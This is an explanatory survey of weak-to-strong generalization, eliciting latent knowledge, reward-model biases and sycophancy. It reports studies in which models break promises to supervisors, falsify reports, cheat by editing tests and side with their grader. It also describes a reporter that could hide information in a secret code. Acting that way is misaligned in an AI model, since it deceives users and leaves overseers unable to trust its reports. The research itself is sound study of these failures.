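How much can a student gain? Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an answer for tasks where the labels are numbers and error is the average squared difference from the truth. They define misfit as the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels after training, and prove that

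student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The proof is geometric. Treat every possible rule for answering as a point, with squared distance equal to the average squared difference between two rules' answers. Training moves the student to the point S, which is the closest it can get to the teacher's point T. The truth F is also a point that the student can reach, and so is every point on the line from S to F. The angle at S between the directions to T and F must then be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards F would bring the student closer to T. Pythagoras's theorem, extended to such angles, gives

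|T − F|² ≥ |T − S|² + |S − F|²

The three terms are the teacher's error, the misfit and the student's error.

Suppose a teacher estimates each day's rainfall, and the true rainfall is a linear function of air pressure. A student trained on these estimates can represent only linear functions of pressure. The teacher guesses too high on some days of the week and too low on others, which adds 4 to its squared error, and exaggerates the effect of pressure, which adds 1. If pressure doesn't depend on the day of the week, the student can't reproduce the weekly pattern but does learn the exaggeration. The teacher's error is therefore 5, the misfit between student and teacher is 4, and the student's error is 1. If the weekly pattern added 1 and the exaggeration added 4, the teacher's error would still be 5, but the student's would be 4.

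The bound needs several assumptions:

- The set of rules that the student can learn is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two rules is also in the set. This holds if training changes only a network's last linear layer, but usually not if it changes the whole network.
- The student can represent the truth.
- Training finds the rule that best fits the teacher's labels over all possible data.

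Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions by adding error terms, which shrink as the student becomes able to represent the truth more closely and as the data grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumptions that the set is convex and contains the truth, but its result holds only on average over training runs and includes a remainder. The remainder disappears if the student's answers match the average of the teachers that could have produced that student.

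These results don't mean that disagreement is valuable in itself. A student that replaced half its answers with guesses would disagree with its teacher more and usually be less accurate.

### What the student can represent

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which part of the teacher's error a student inherits when the student is a linear model with fixed features, fitted by least squares. They split the teacher's error e into a part that the student can represent, e_in, and a part that it can't, e_out. Then

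student's error = A + |e_in|²

gain over the teacher = |e_out|² − A

A is the error the student would have if it learned from perfect labels. In one example, the weak teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the larger part of the teachers' errors.

A developer therefore shouldn't choose a teacher by accuracy alone. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled examples and the teachers' answers don't in general determine which teacher is best for the student, or even whether the student will improve on its teacher. In another example, the teachers and students give the same answers in two worlds, but one student has a gain of −1 in the first and 3 in the second. In both worlds, the student drops the same part of its teacher's answers, which is correct in the first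 world and wrong in the second.

Disagreement between several teachers doesn't solve the problem, because it shows how their errors differ but not what error they share. Identifying the shared error requires some correct labels. Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels required depends on how many differences between candidate students remain unresolved, not on the total number of features the student uses.

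*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows for linear regression that a student learns to ignore the part of the truth that its teacher cannot represent, even though it could have learned that part from correct labels. The same student can filter out much of the teacher's noise.

Systematic errors often come from spurious correlations, such as the tendency of cows to appear on grass and camels on sand. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied a teacher that learns from data with few exceptions, such as cows on sand, and then labels new data for a student. In their linear model, the student always improves on its teacher if exceptions are equally common in both datasets and the teacher labels enough examples. If exceptions are more common in one dataset than the other, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference,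 and the student may fail to improve even with unlimited examples.

So a shared imbalance doesn't by itself prevent a gain, and giving the student more balanced data than its teacher had can reduce the gain. The student improves more when it represents backgrounds differently from its teacher, which fits the idea that students inherit the errors they can represent. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrained students on the examples the students were most confident about, which improved accuracy on several image datasets when the two proportions differed greatly. This depends on confidence being a good guide to which labels are correct. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that wrong labels given with high confidence can do severe damage when the new data differ from the old, and proposes learning when to trust the teacher.

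### Stopping early and using fewer labels

A student can avoid some systematic errors it could represent if training stops early enough. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a simple teacher that can only guess on images without easy clues, and a stronger student that can also learn the hard clues. With plenty of data, the student learned the clues before it learned the teacher's mistakes, and its error on new images fell almost to zero. When training continued until the student fitted every label, that error rose back to nearly the teacher's.

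Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language datasets and 5 on the preference data, but finding the peak required correct labels.

More data from the same teacher can also make a student worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied linear regression with a teacher and a student of equal capacity, both trained until they fitted their data exactly. The student did better than its teacher only with an intermediate number of labels, because it learned too little from fewer and copied the teacher's noise when given more. This noise came from random errors in the teacher's own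 training data, which became systematic because the trained teacher repeats them in a fixed way. They cite a study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar decline in language models. Extra labels can sometimes help if the student has more features than its teacher.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies other, more favourable exceptions, in which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's. Reducing the teacher's error to a tenth then reduces the student's to a hundredth. Under other stopping times and target functions, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

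Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes, although a larger network has more capacity to represent them. One possible reason is that these students had never learned to predict a small language model's mistakes. But language models learn from vast amounts of text containing human mistakes, so it may be much easier for a student to learn what human teachers would say.

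## The diamond in the vault and two ways to answer correctly

Even if people label every training example correctly, a model can learn what people would say instead of what is true. The two agree throughout the training data and differ only on later cases that people misjudge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* through a thought experiment about a vault.

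### A predictor and its reporter

An AI system protects a diamond by operating the vault's sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor, a network that uses camera footage and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and under one of them a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor has to take the picture into account somewhere in its internal state. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such information when the footage doesn't reveal it.

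Developers could add a reporter, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on people's answers about clips that are easy to judge, and hope it also answers correctly about harder ones.

Two different reporters would fit this training data perfectly. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's internal state corresponds to the diamond and reports that. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted footage to work out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that answer.

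Suppose the training data contain 1,000 clips, and people judged all of them correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer all 1,000 correctly, so the developers can't tell from these answers which one they have. They then test the reporter on 20 new clips in which a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing fake image. A direct translator would get all 20 right, while a human simulator would get them all wrong. If people had misjudged 10 of the training clips, the simulator would still match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training would favour the simulator.

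*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a "human simulator" need not aim to please people. A reporter that ignores the predictor and reasons directly about the footage, much as a person would, gives the same answers. It fails on the fake images because it lacks the predictor's knowledge, which comes from far more footage than people could ever label.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about this situation. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a model can learn, every model that earns the highest possible reward copies the evaluator's judgement, including the mistakes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator, provided the method doesn't favour any of the models that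 do equally well in training.

The second theorem shows only that this is possible, not how likely it is. Real training methods are more likely to find some solutions than others, for instance simpler ones. Developers could therefore try to find a method that is more likely to produce the translator, or collect data on which the two reporters give different answers.

### Harder training examples

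Christiano and colleagues test each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a way the predictor and people might reason that would make training produce a bad reporter. The counterexample has to be possible but needn't be likely, because they want a method that works whatever the predictor learns. In most of their examples, both the predictor and people reason with a network of linked variables. A person's network has variables such as "diamond" and "robber", and the predictor's may have entirely different ones.

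One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the clips. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while someone watching the footage checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the watcher gets the label wrong.

But another bad reporter still answers correctly, because it checks all 100 weaknesses. It reasons better than any human, but only with variables that people already have. The table adds 20 clips of the operator's tricks to the earlier example.

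| Clips | Direct translator | Simulator of a human watcher | Ideal reasoner within the human picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training clips that people judge correctly | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 training clips with tricks that only the operator noticed | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 new clips with tricks that rely on physics unknown to people | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The operator's labels rule out the simulator of the watcher, but the ideal reasoner and the translator both fit all 1,020 training labels. Neither people nor networks can reason perfectly about everything they have concepts for, so the realistic version of the ideal reasoner reasons as well as it can.

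AI assistants could help people discover new science, which would let them recognise and label more tricks. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than explaining it to people. For example, a large network might predict how proteins fold long before any assistant could explain why each one folds that way. The predictor could then stay ahead of the best science that assistants could help produce with the same amount of computation.

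Developers might instead search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. In the worst case, the picture that predicts best contains nothing that people recognise as a diamond, so they could use it to predict the footage but not to say whether the diamond is safe.

### Penalties on the reporter

If two reporters fit the training data equally well, a small penalty on one can determine which one training produces. A penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator, because it only has to map the predictor's variables to human ones, while the simulator has to model everything a person uses to interpret the footage.

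But the size of that dictionary depends on the predictor. Suppose a simulator always takes 10 million parameters. A translator might take 1 million for a predictor that tracks solid objects, but 50 million for one that tracks atoms. The penalty would select the translator in the first case and the simulator in the second.

A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about it. The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, whereas the simulator has to make its own. If the training clips posed hard enough problems, the translator might always be faster, but the researchers don't know how to construct such clips.

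They also considered the order in which the predictor works things out. It may work out that a thief takes the diamond well before it works out whether the camera will later show any sign of the theft, so penalising a reporter for using late results should favour the translator. But a robber might first tamper with the camera, then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe then finishes before the translator.

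Consistency checks compare the reporter's answers about different clips. Suppose a thief hides behind a fake screen in two nearly identical clips, and the screen tears in only one. If the reporter mentions the theft only in the clip where the screen tears, people have reason to suspect that it is a simulator. But training with such checks could produce a reporter whose false story is consistent enough to pass them all. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They call their argument "very far from watertight", and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

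### Proposals from the prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which devised the thought experiment, offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in prizes, 32 of them for proposals that survived all the counterexamples already listed. The organisers then found counterexamples to these proposals too.

One winner proposed penalising sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief takes one second to raise a fake screen in front of the camera, then halves that time on each attempt until, on the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames. The tenth theft is almost the same event as the ninth, so the translator's answers barely change, while the simulator suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. But the predictor might store facts in something like sentences. Inserting "not" would then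 barely change its internal state but reverse the meaning, so the translator's answers would jump too.

Several others proposed rewarding the reporter if its answers help a second AI system with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. An honest description of the vault should be more useful for this than a description of what people believe. But a reporter could also send the second system information in a secret code, using its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

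Another idea was to train the model on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, numbered in order, and then ask for the answer of an evaluator far beyond the last one, such as number 1,000. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may learn how the training process produces answers for each number. The process has no evaluator 1,000, so the model's answer for that number could be anything.

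Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried something similar on a small scale. A language model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When the prompt then described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Results varied widely, and three of the nine runs barely improved.

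This is an easier problem than the one in the prize proposal. Whenever s was below 1, the model earned more by rejecting wrong answers, so the training included evaluators who favoured the truth. The researchers also knew every correct sum and used it to calculate the reward, which nobody can do for a fake image that fools every evaluator.

### Many readings of the same network

A reporter that reads its answers from the predictor's internal state may still not be a direct translator, because it may map that state to the wrong answers. Suppose the internal state consists of 4,096 numbers and the reporter is a weighted sum of them. If no clip's internal state is a weighted sum of the other clips' states, then with suitable weights the reporter can give any set of answers about up to 4,096 clips. There are 2²⁰, or just over a million, ways to answer yes or no about the 20 new clips. For each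 of them, some reporter gives those answers and is also right about all 1,000 training clips.

Each of these reporters corresponds to an interpretation of the network under which all the training answers are true. Depending on the interpretation, "diamond" refers to the diamond, the state of the camera, or a meaningless mixture of numbers. A reporter therefore needs to do more than be faithful to the predictor under some interpretation, because the training answers don't determine which one people intended.

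Thousands more clips or a preference for simple readings would rule out most of the meaningless mixtures. But if the predictor also models the guards, a reporter could read "diamond" as "the guards believe the diamond is there". This reading is simple and fits every training clip that people judged correctly.

Developers could try to make the reporter read the predictor correctly by training it on explanations from researchers who trace what each part of the predictor does, perhaps from early in the predictor's training, when it is still simple. The reporter would then have evidence about the predictor's structure as well as about people's answers, but it would also learn the researchers' systematic mistakes.

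### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied part of the problem experimentally. They trained language models to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors if "Bob" appeared. They used 12 datasets and eight base models, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

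Bob's errors follow rules. For addition, he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 41 + 25 = 76 true. In natural language inference, he relies on whether the hypothesis contains a word such as "not" or "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues found that annotators habitually used such words.

The researchers trained linear probes on the models' activations using only prompts with Alice, then tested them on prompts with Bob. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best transferred probe ranked a true statement above a false one 79% of the time, compared with 53% for a probe trained to predict Bob's own answers and 87% for one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. It therefore recovered about 75% of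 the gap.

This is encouraging because the probes could have learned to predict the model's output instead. In Alice's contexts, the model is about to give the correct answer, so the training labels do not distinguish the two. Probes in the middle layers still found the correct answer when the model was about to give Bob's, but some probes in later layers followed the model's output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer on questions like those in its training. This rule requires no labels from Bob's contexts, although they devised it after seeing that middle layers transfer better.

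The results depended on the method and the prompts. CCS, which looks for truth without labels, recovered 54% of the gap when it was limited to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it used all the questions. For one model, varying the wording of the prompts lowered the average across probing methods from 63% to 41%.

The vault is harder than the experiment by Mallen and colleagues in three ways. They trained each model to state the correct answer whenever Alice appeared, which encouraged it to compute the very variable the probes looked for. The vault's predictor learns only to predict footage and may have no variable that matches the human idea of a diamond. A linear probe is also too simple to work out what a person would conclude, but a larger reporter might. Finally, Bob disagrees with Alice on many of the training questions, so a probe that had learned Bob's rule would have failed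 during training, whereas a human simulator makes no mistakes on the vault's training questions.

### Other tests of hidden knowledge

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, had already built a version of the vault in which the misleading signal does fit all the trusted data. Each example is a short computer program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault. Three measurements check whether the vault's contents shine like a diamond, are as hard as one and have its name. In the trusted data, which consist of 5,000 simple programs, the measurements always agree with the truth. Another 20,000 programs include some in which all three measurements indicate a diamond although it is gone, for example because the robber left an equally hard rock and someone overwrote the other two measurements.

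Four techniques that don't use the true labels distinguished real diamonds from fakes better than ordinary training did, though none matched a probe trained on those labels. One of them trains a probe to recognise programs whose measurements disagree, so it relies on tampering clumsy enough to fool one measurement but not another. On the more realistic task of judging whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no technique came much closer than ordinary training did to the probe trained on true labels.

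Developers might settle for a warning that something unusual is happening inside a network, even if they can't tell what the true answer is. Mallen and colleagues tried this too, and their best detectors ranked Bob's hard questions as more unusual than Alice's about 95% of the time. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many more detectors on quirky models. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

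Canavan and colleagues also tried combining methods that need no labels with probes trained on easy labelled questions, hoping the easy questions would rule out misleading features. This sometimes helped, but not reliably.

In all these experiments, researchers had planted the false answers or misleading measurements. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studied Chinese language models that their developers had trained to censor political topics. The models often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests, for example, but sometimes answer correctly. On 90 such questions, the models became more truthful when the researchers removed the usual chat format, showed them examples of truthful answers, or trained them to be honest about unrelated topics, but no technique removed all the false answers. The censored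 models could also classify their own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored model could.

One of the most effective prompts was a transcript in which a censored AI answers a question and an "Unbiased AI" then answers it again. The model often wrote false statements for the censored AI and true ones for the other. It could do this by imitating a different kind of speaker for each answer, because many people have written accurately about Tiananmen Square. Nobody has written down what happened to the diamond in the vault, so the model has no better-informed author to imitate in that case.

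## What a reward model learns from preference comparisons

Developers who train assistants face a milder version of the vault problem. They have no formula for a good answer, so they show annotators two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices and use its scores to train the assistant. But the data show only which answer an annotator picked, which may not be the better one.

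### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(a chosen over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Here r(a) is the score of answer a. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so only the differences between scores have meaning.

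An answer's lead in reward over another reflects how often people pick it, not how much better it is. Suppose annotators pick a polite answer over a blunt one 73% of the time. They may all find the two nearly equal and waver, or 73% of them may always prefer politeness and the rest always prefer bluntness. The polite answer gets a lead of 1 in both cases. It would get the same lead if nobody cared about tone and annotators picked it 73% of the time because it looked more accurate.

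### Lists, length and the base model

Surface features can explain some of the same choices as quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. They may have done so because lists can make an answer clearer, but a reward model can fit many of the same choices by scoring answers with lists higher.

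To separate the two, the researchers rewrote answers to strengthen one feature (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the reward models' preferences conflicted with the majority's in 39.4% of cases. On average, a stronger feature made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (a correlation of −0.12) and reward models more likely to favour it (+0.36). The exception was flattery, which reward models favoured about as often as people did. Further training on pairs that labelled the answer with the stronger feature as worse reduced the conflicts only to 32.5%.

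A reward model's preference for length is hard to remove because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which balancing the data for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by using school mathematics, where padding a correct answer does not make it wrong. Preferring a wrong answer just because it is longer is then clearly an error.

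A reward model's scores depend on pretraining as well as on the annotators. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's leanings. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings, then used them to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma versions favoured words about love and relationships.

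With 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. Between another pair of reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, a gap remained after more than 630,000. The same difference appeared in the two base models' word probabilities, before any training on annotators' comparisons. A reward model's values can therefore come partly from the people who wrote its pretraining text, or from other choices made in pretraining.

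### Disagreement that the reward model cannot see

Annotators also differ. Methods such as Dawid-Skene keep track of who gave which label, but a standard reward model pools all the choices anonymously. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and their mood that day.

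In one example, a company trains a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves most users a little time but leaves a few without information they badly need.

The researchers prove that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average rate of winning against the other options. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of annotators who choose the answer in each row over the answer in each column. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry scores that fit these choices best, with C set to 0.

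| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

B comes first, although most annotators prefer A to B. The reason lies in how the scores fit the data. Training stops improving the fit when, for every option a,

Σ_b P_model(a chosen over b) = Σ_b P_data(a chosen over b)

The model reproduces each answer's total wins, so it must give higher scores to answers with more wins. It can't reproduce the win rate for every pair, because one score per answer can't represent two groups with different rankings. With the scores in the table, it predicts that 42% of annotators choose A over B, but 60% do.

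B leads only because C is included in the comparisons. If annotators compared only A and B, A would have the higher score. A is also a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select such winners as a known flaw of Borda count. Annotators who understood the rule could exploit it. If the 60% falsely ranked C above B, the sums would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so their favourite, A, would win.

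The ranking also doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Say the majority values A at 10 and B at 1, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. The average is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 for A and 1 for B, so the reward model prefers the answer that is far worse on average. But if the majority valued A at only 2 and the minority valued B at 10, the averages would be 1.2 for A and 4.6 for B. Everyone's ranking, and therefore every comparison, could be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can in general recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, so average value isn't identifiable, in the sense used for the rain reports from Leeds.

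The theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared. If annotators compared A with B much more often than either with C, A would rank first. The researchers also prove that the learned order does match average value if the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. Passing moods might meet this condition, but differences in need do not, such as when some people need an answer that others find useless.

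### Predicting a spread of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts an average μ and a spread σ, and replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

P(a chosen over b) = Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a's average is 1 higher than b's, a wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5 and only 64% of the time when both are 2. The model can thus account for inconsistent choices by giving an answer a wide spread, and the spread remains however much data it receives.

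The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model did not learn which instruction applied to which pair. They then collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
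|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness choices only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness choices only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, using its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, using its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer by the pessimistic end of its predicted distribution, which penalises answers that do well by one standard and badly by the other. Predicting a distribution didn't help without this step. Scoring answers this way is also a value judgement. Applied to the true values in the first version of the example, it would favour B, which everyone values at 1, over A, which has a much higher average value but is worth nothing to 40% of people.

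### Agreement with the user

The best-known sign that assistants learn to please people is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts don't warrant it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

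"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether annotators had encouraged sycophancy. It used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then predicted the annotators' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

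The researchers then wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

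These judges did not hold the misconceptions, so the false answers did not flatter them. They also had no internet access, so their mistakes reflect what they could check. A reward model trained on such choices would learn the limits of their knowledge, much as a human simulator would.

Training against a reward model can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard goal of this training, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal result reweights every answer y:

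new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β · r(y))

A larger β means stronger training. Suppose annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, so its reward is about 0.4 higher, and the original model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time. If the answers don't differ in any other way, the trained model agrees 65% of the time at β = 5 and 93% at β = 10. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights exp(β · r). If the original model almost never agrees with false claims, training has little agreement to amplify.

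### The case that approval and quality coincide

Newer measurements suggest that annotators favor agreement less than this history implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They graded answers in three preference datasets by how far they validated the user's claims. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three.

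Much of this preference for agreeable answers was for agreement with valid claims. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In those cases, annotators for a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. What a reward model learns about agreement therefore depends on whom developers ask and how they ask.

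Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. When the models had learned only from example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, agreement with users' opinions rose most during a later stage, training with automatically checkable rewards.

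The habit of agreeing could therefore come largely from the training text. But other language models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had probably been through preference training, so annotators' tastes may also have contributed to the habit.

Sharma and colleagues' own results also support the view that approval is a fair guide to quality. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. The judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study mostly disliked padding and vagueness, so better reward models might remove those faults without better annotators.

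We have good reason to expect preference data to produce useful assistants, but we can't conclude from this what those assistants have learned. If users are usually right, a reward for agreeing with them fits the data nearly as well as a reward for accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement because the claims are valid, but still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

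### Setting the grader against the developer

To find out whether a model pursues its judge's approval or what the judge was supposed to reward, one has to separate the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did so by changing what models believe about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents according to which the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leadership prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. They measured

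gap = R(grader wants f, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants f, grader doesn't)

where R is how often a copy uses style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. If the documents had covered only the grader, a model that wanted to please its developers might have adopted the grader's style on the assumption that they shared it.

The researchers chose styles with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Besides documents about the grader and OpenAI's leadership, they used documents about users and about EU law, which served as a control. They first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

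They then studied four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest version to the latest, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, though a growing ability to absorb the documents would probably have widened them too.

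Another experiment was about honesty instead of style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise if grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said the leadership wanted the opposite. The late version was therefore honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers then supposedly wanted the task finished. The 87% was close to the model's rate before it learned from any documents. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

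These results are direct evidence that training can make a model depend on its judge's preferences as a variable separate from what users or developers want. They concern an automated code grader, so they don't show that an assistant trained on human comparisons learns to track its annotators in the same way. They also come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests.

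Højmark and colleagues found further support in models that another group had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit tests.

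## Values that refer to people's own picture of the world

People care about things they will never see, but annotators can judge only what they are shown. In *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020), an AI system tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures from two possible worlds and asking which world is better. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but none of the pictures show it. The person rates the two worlds equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide.

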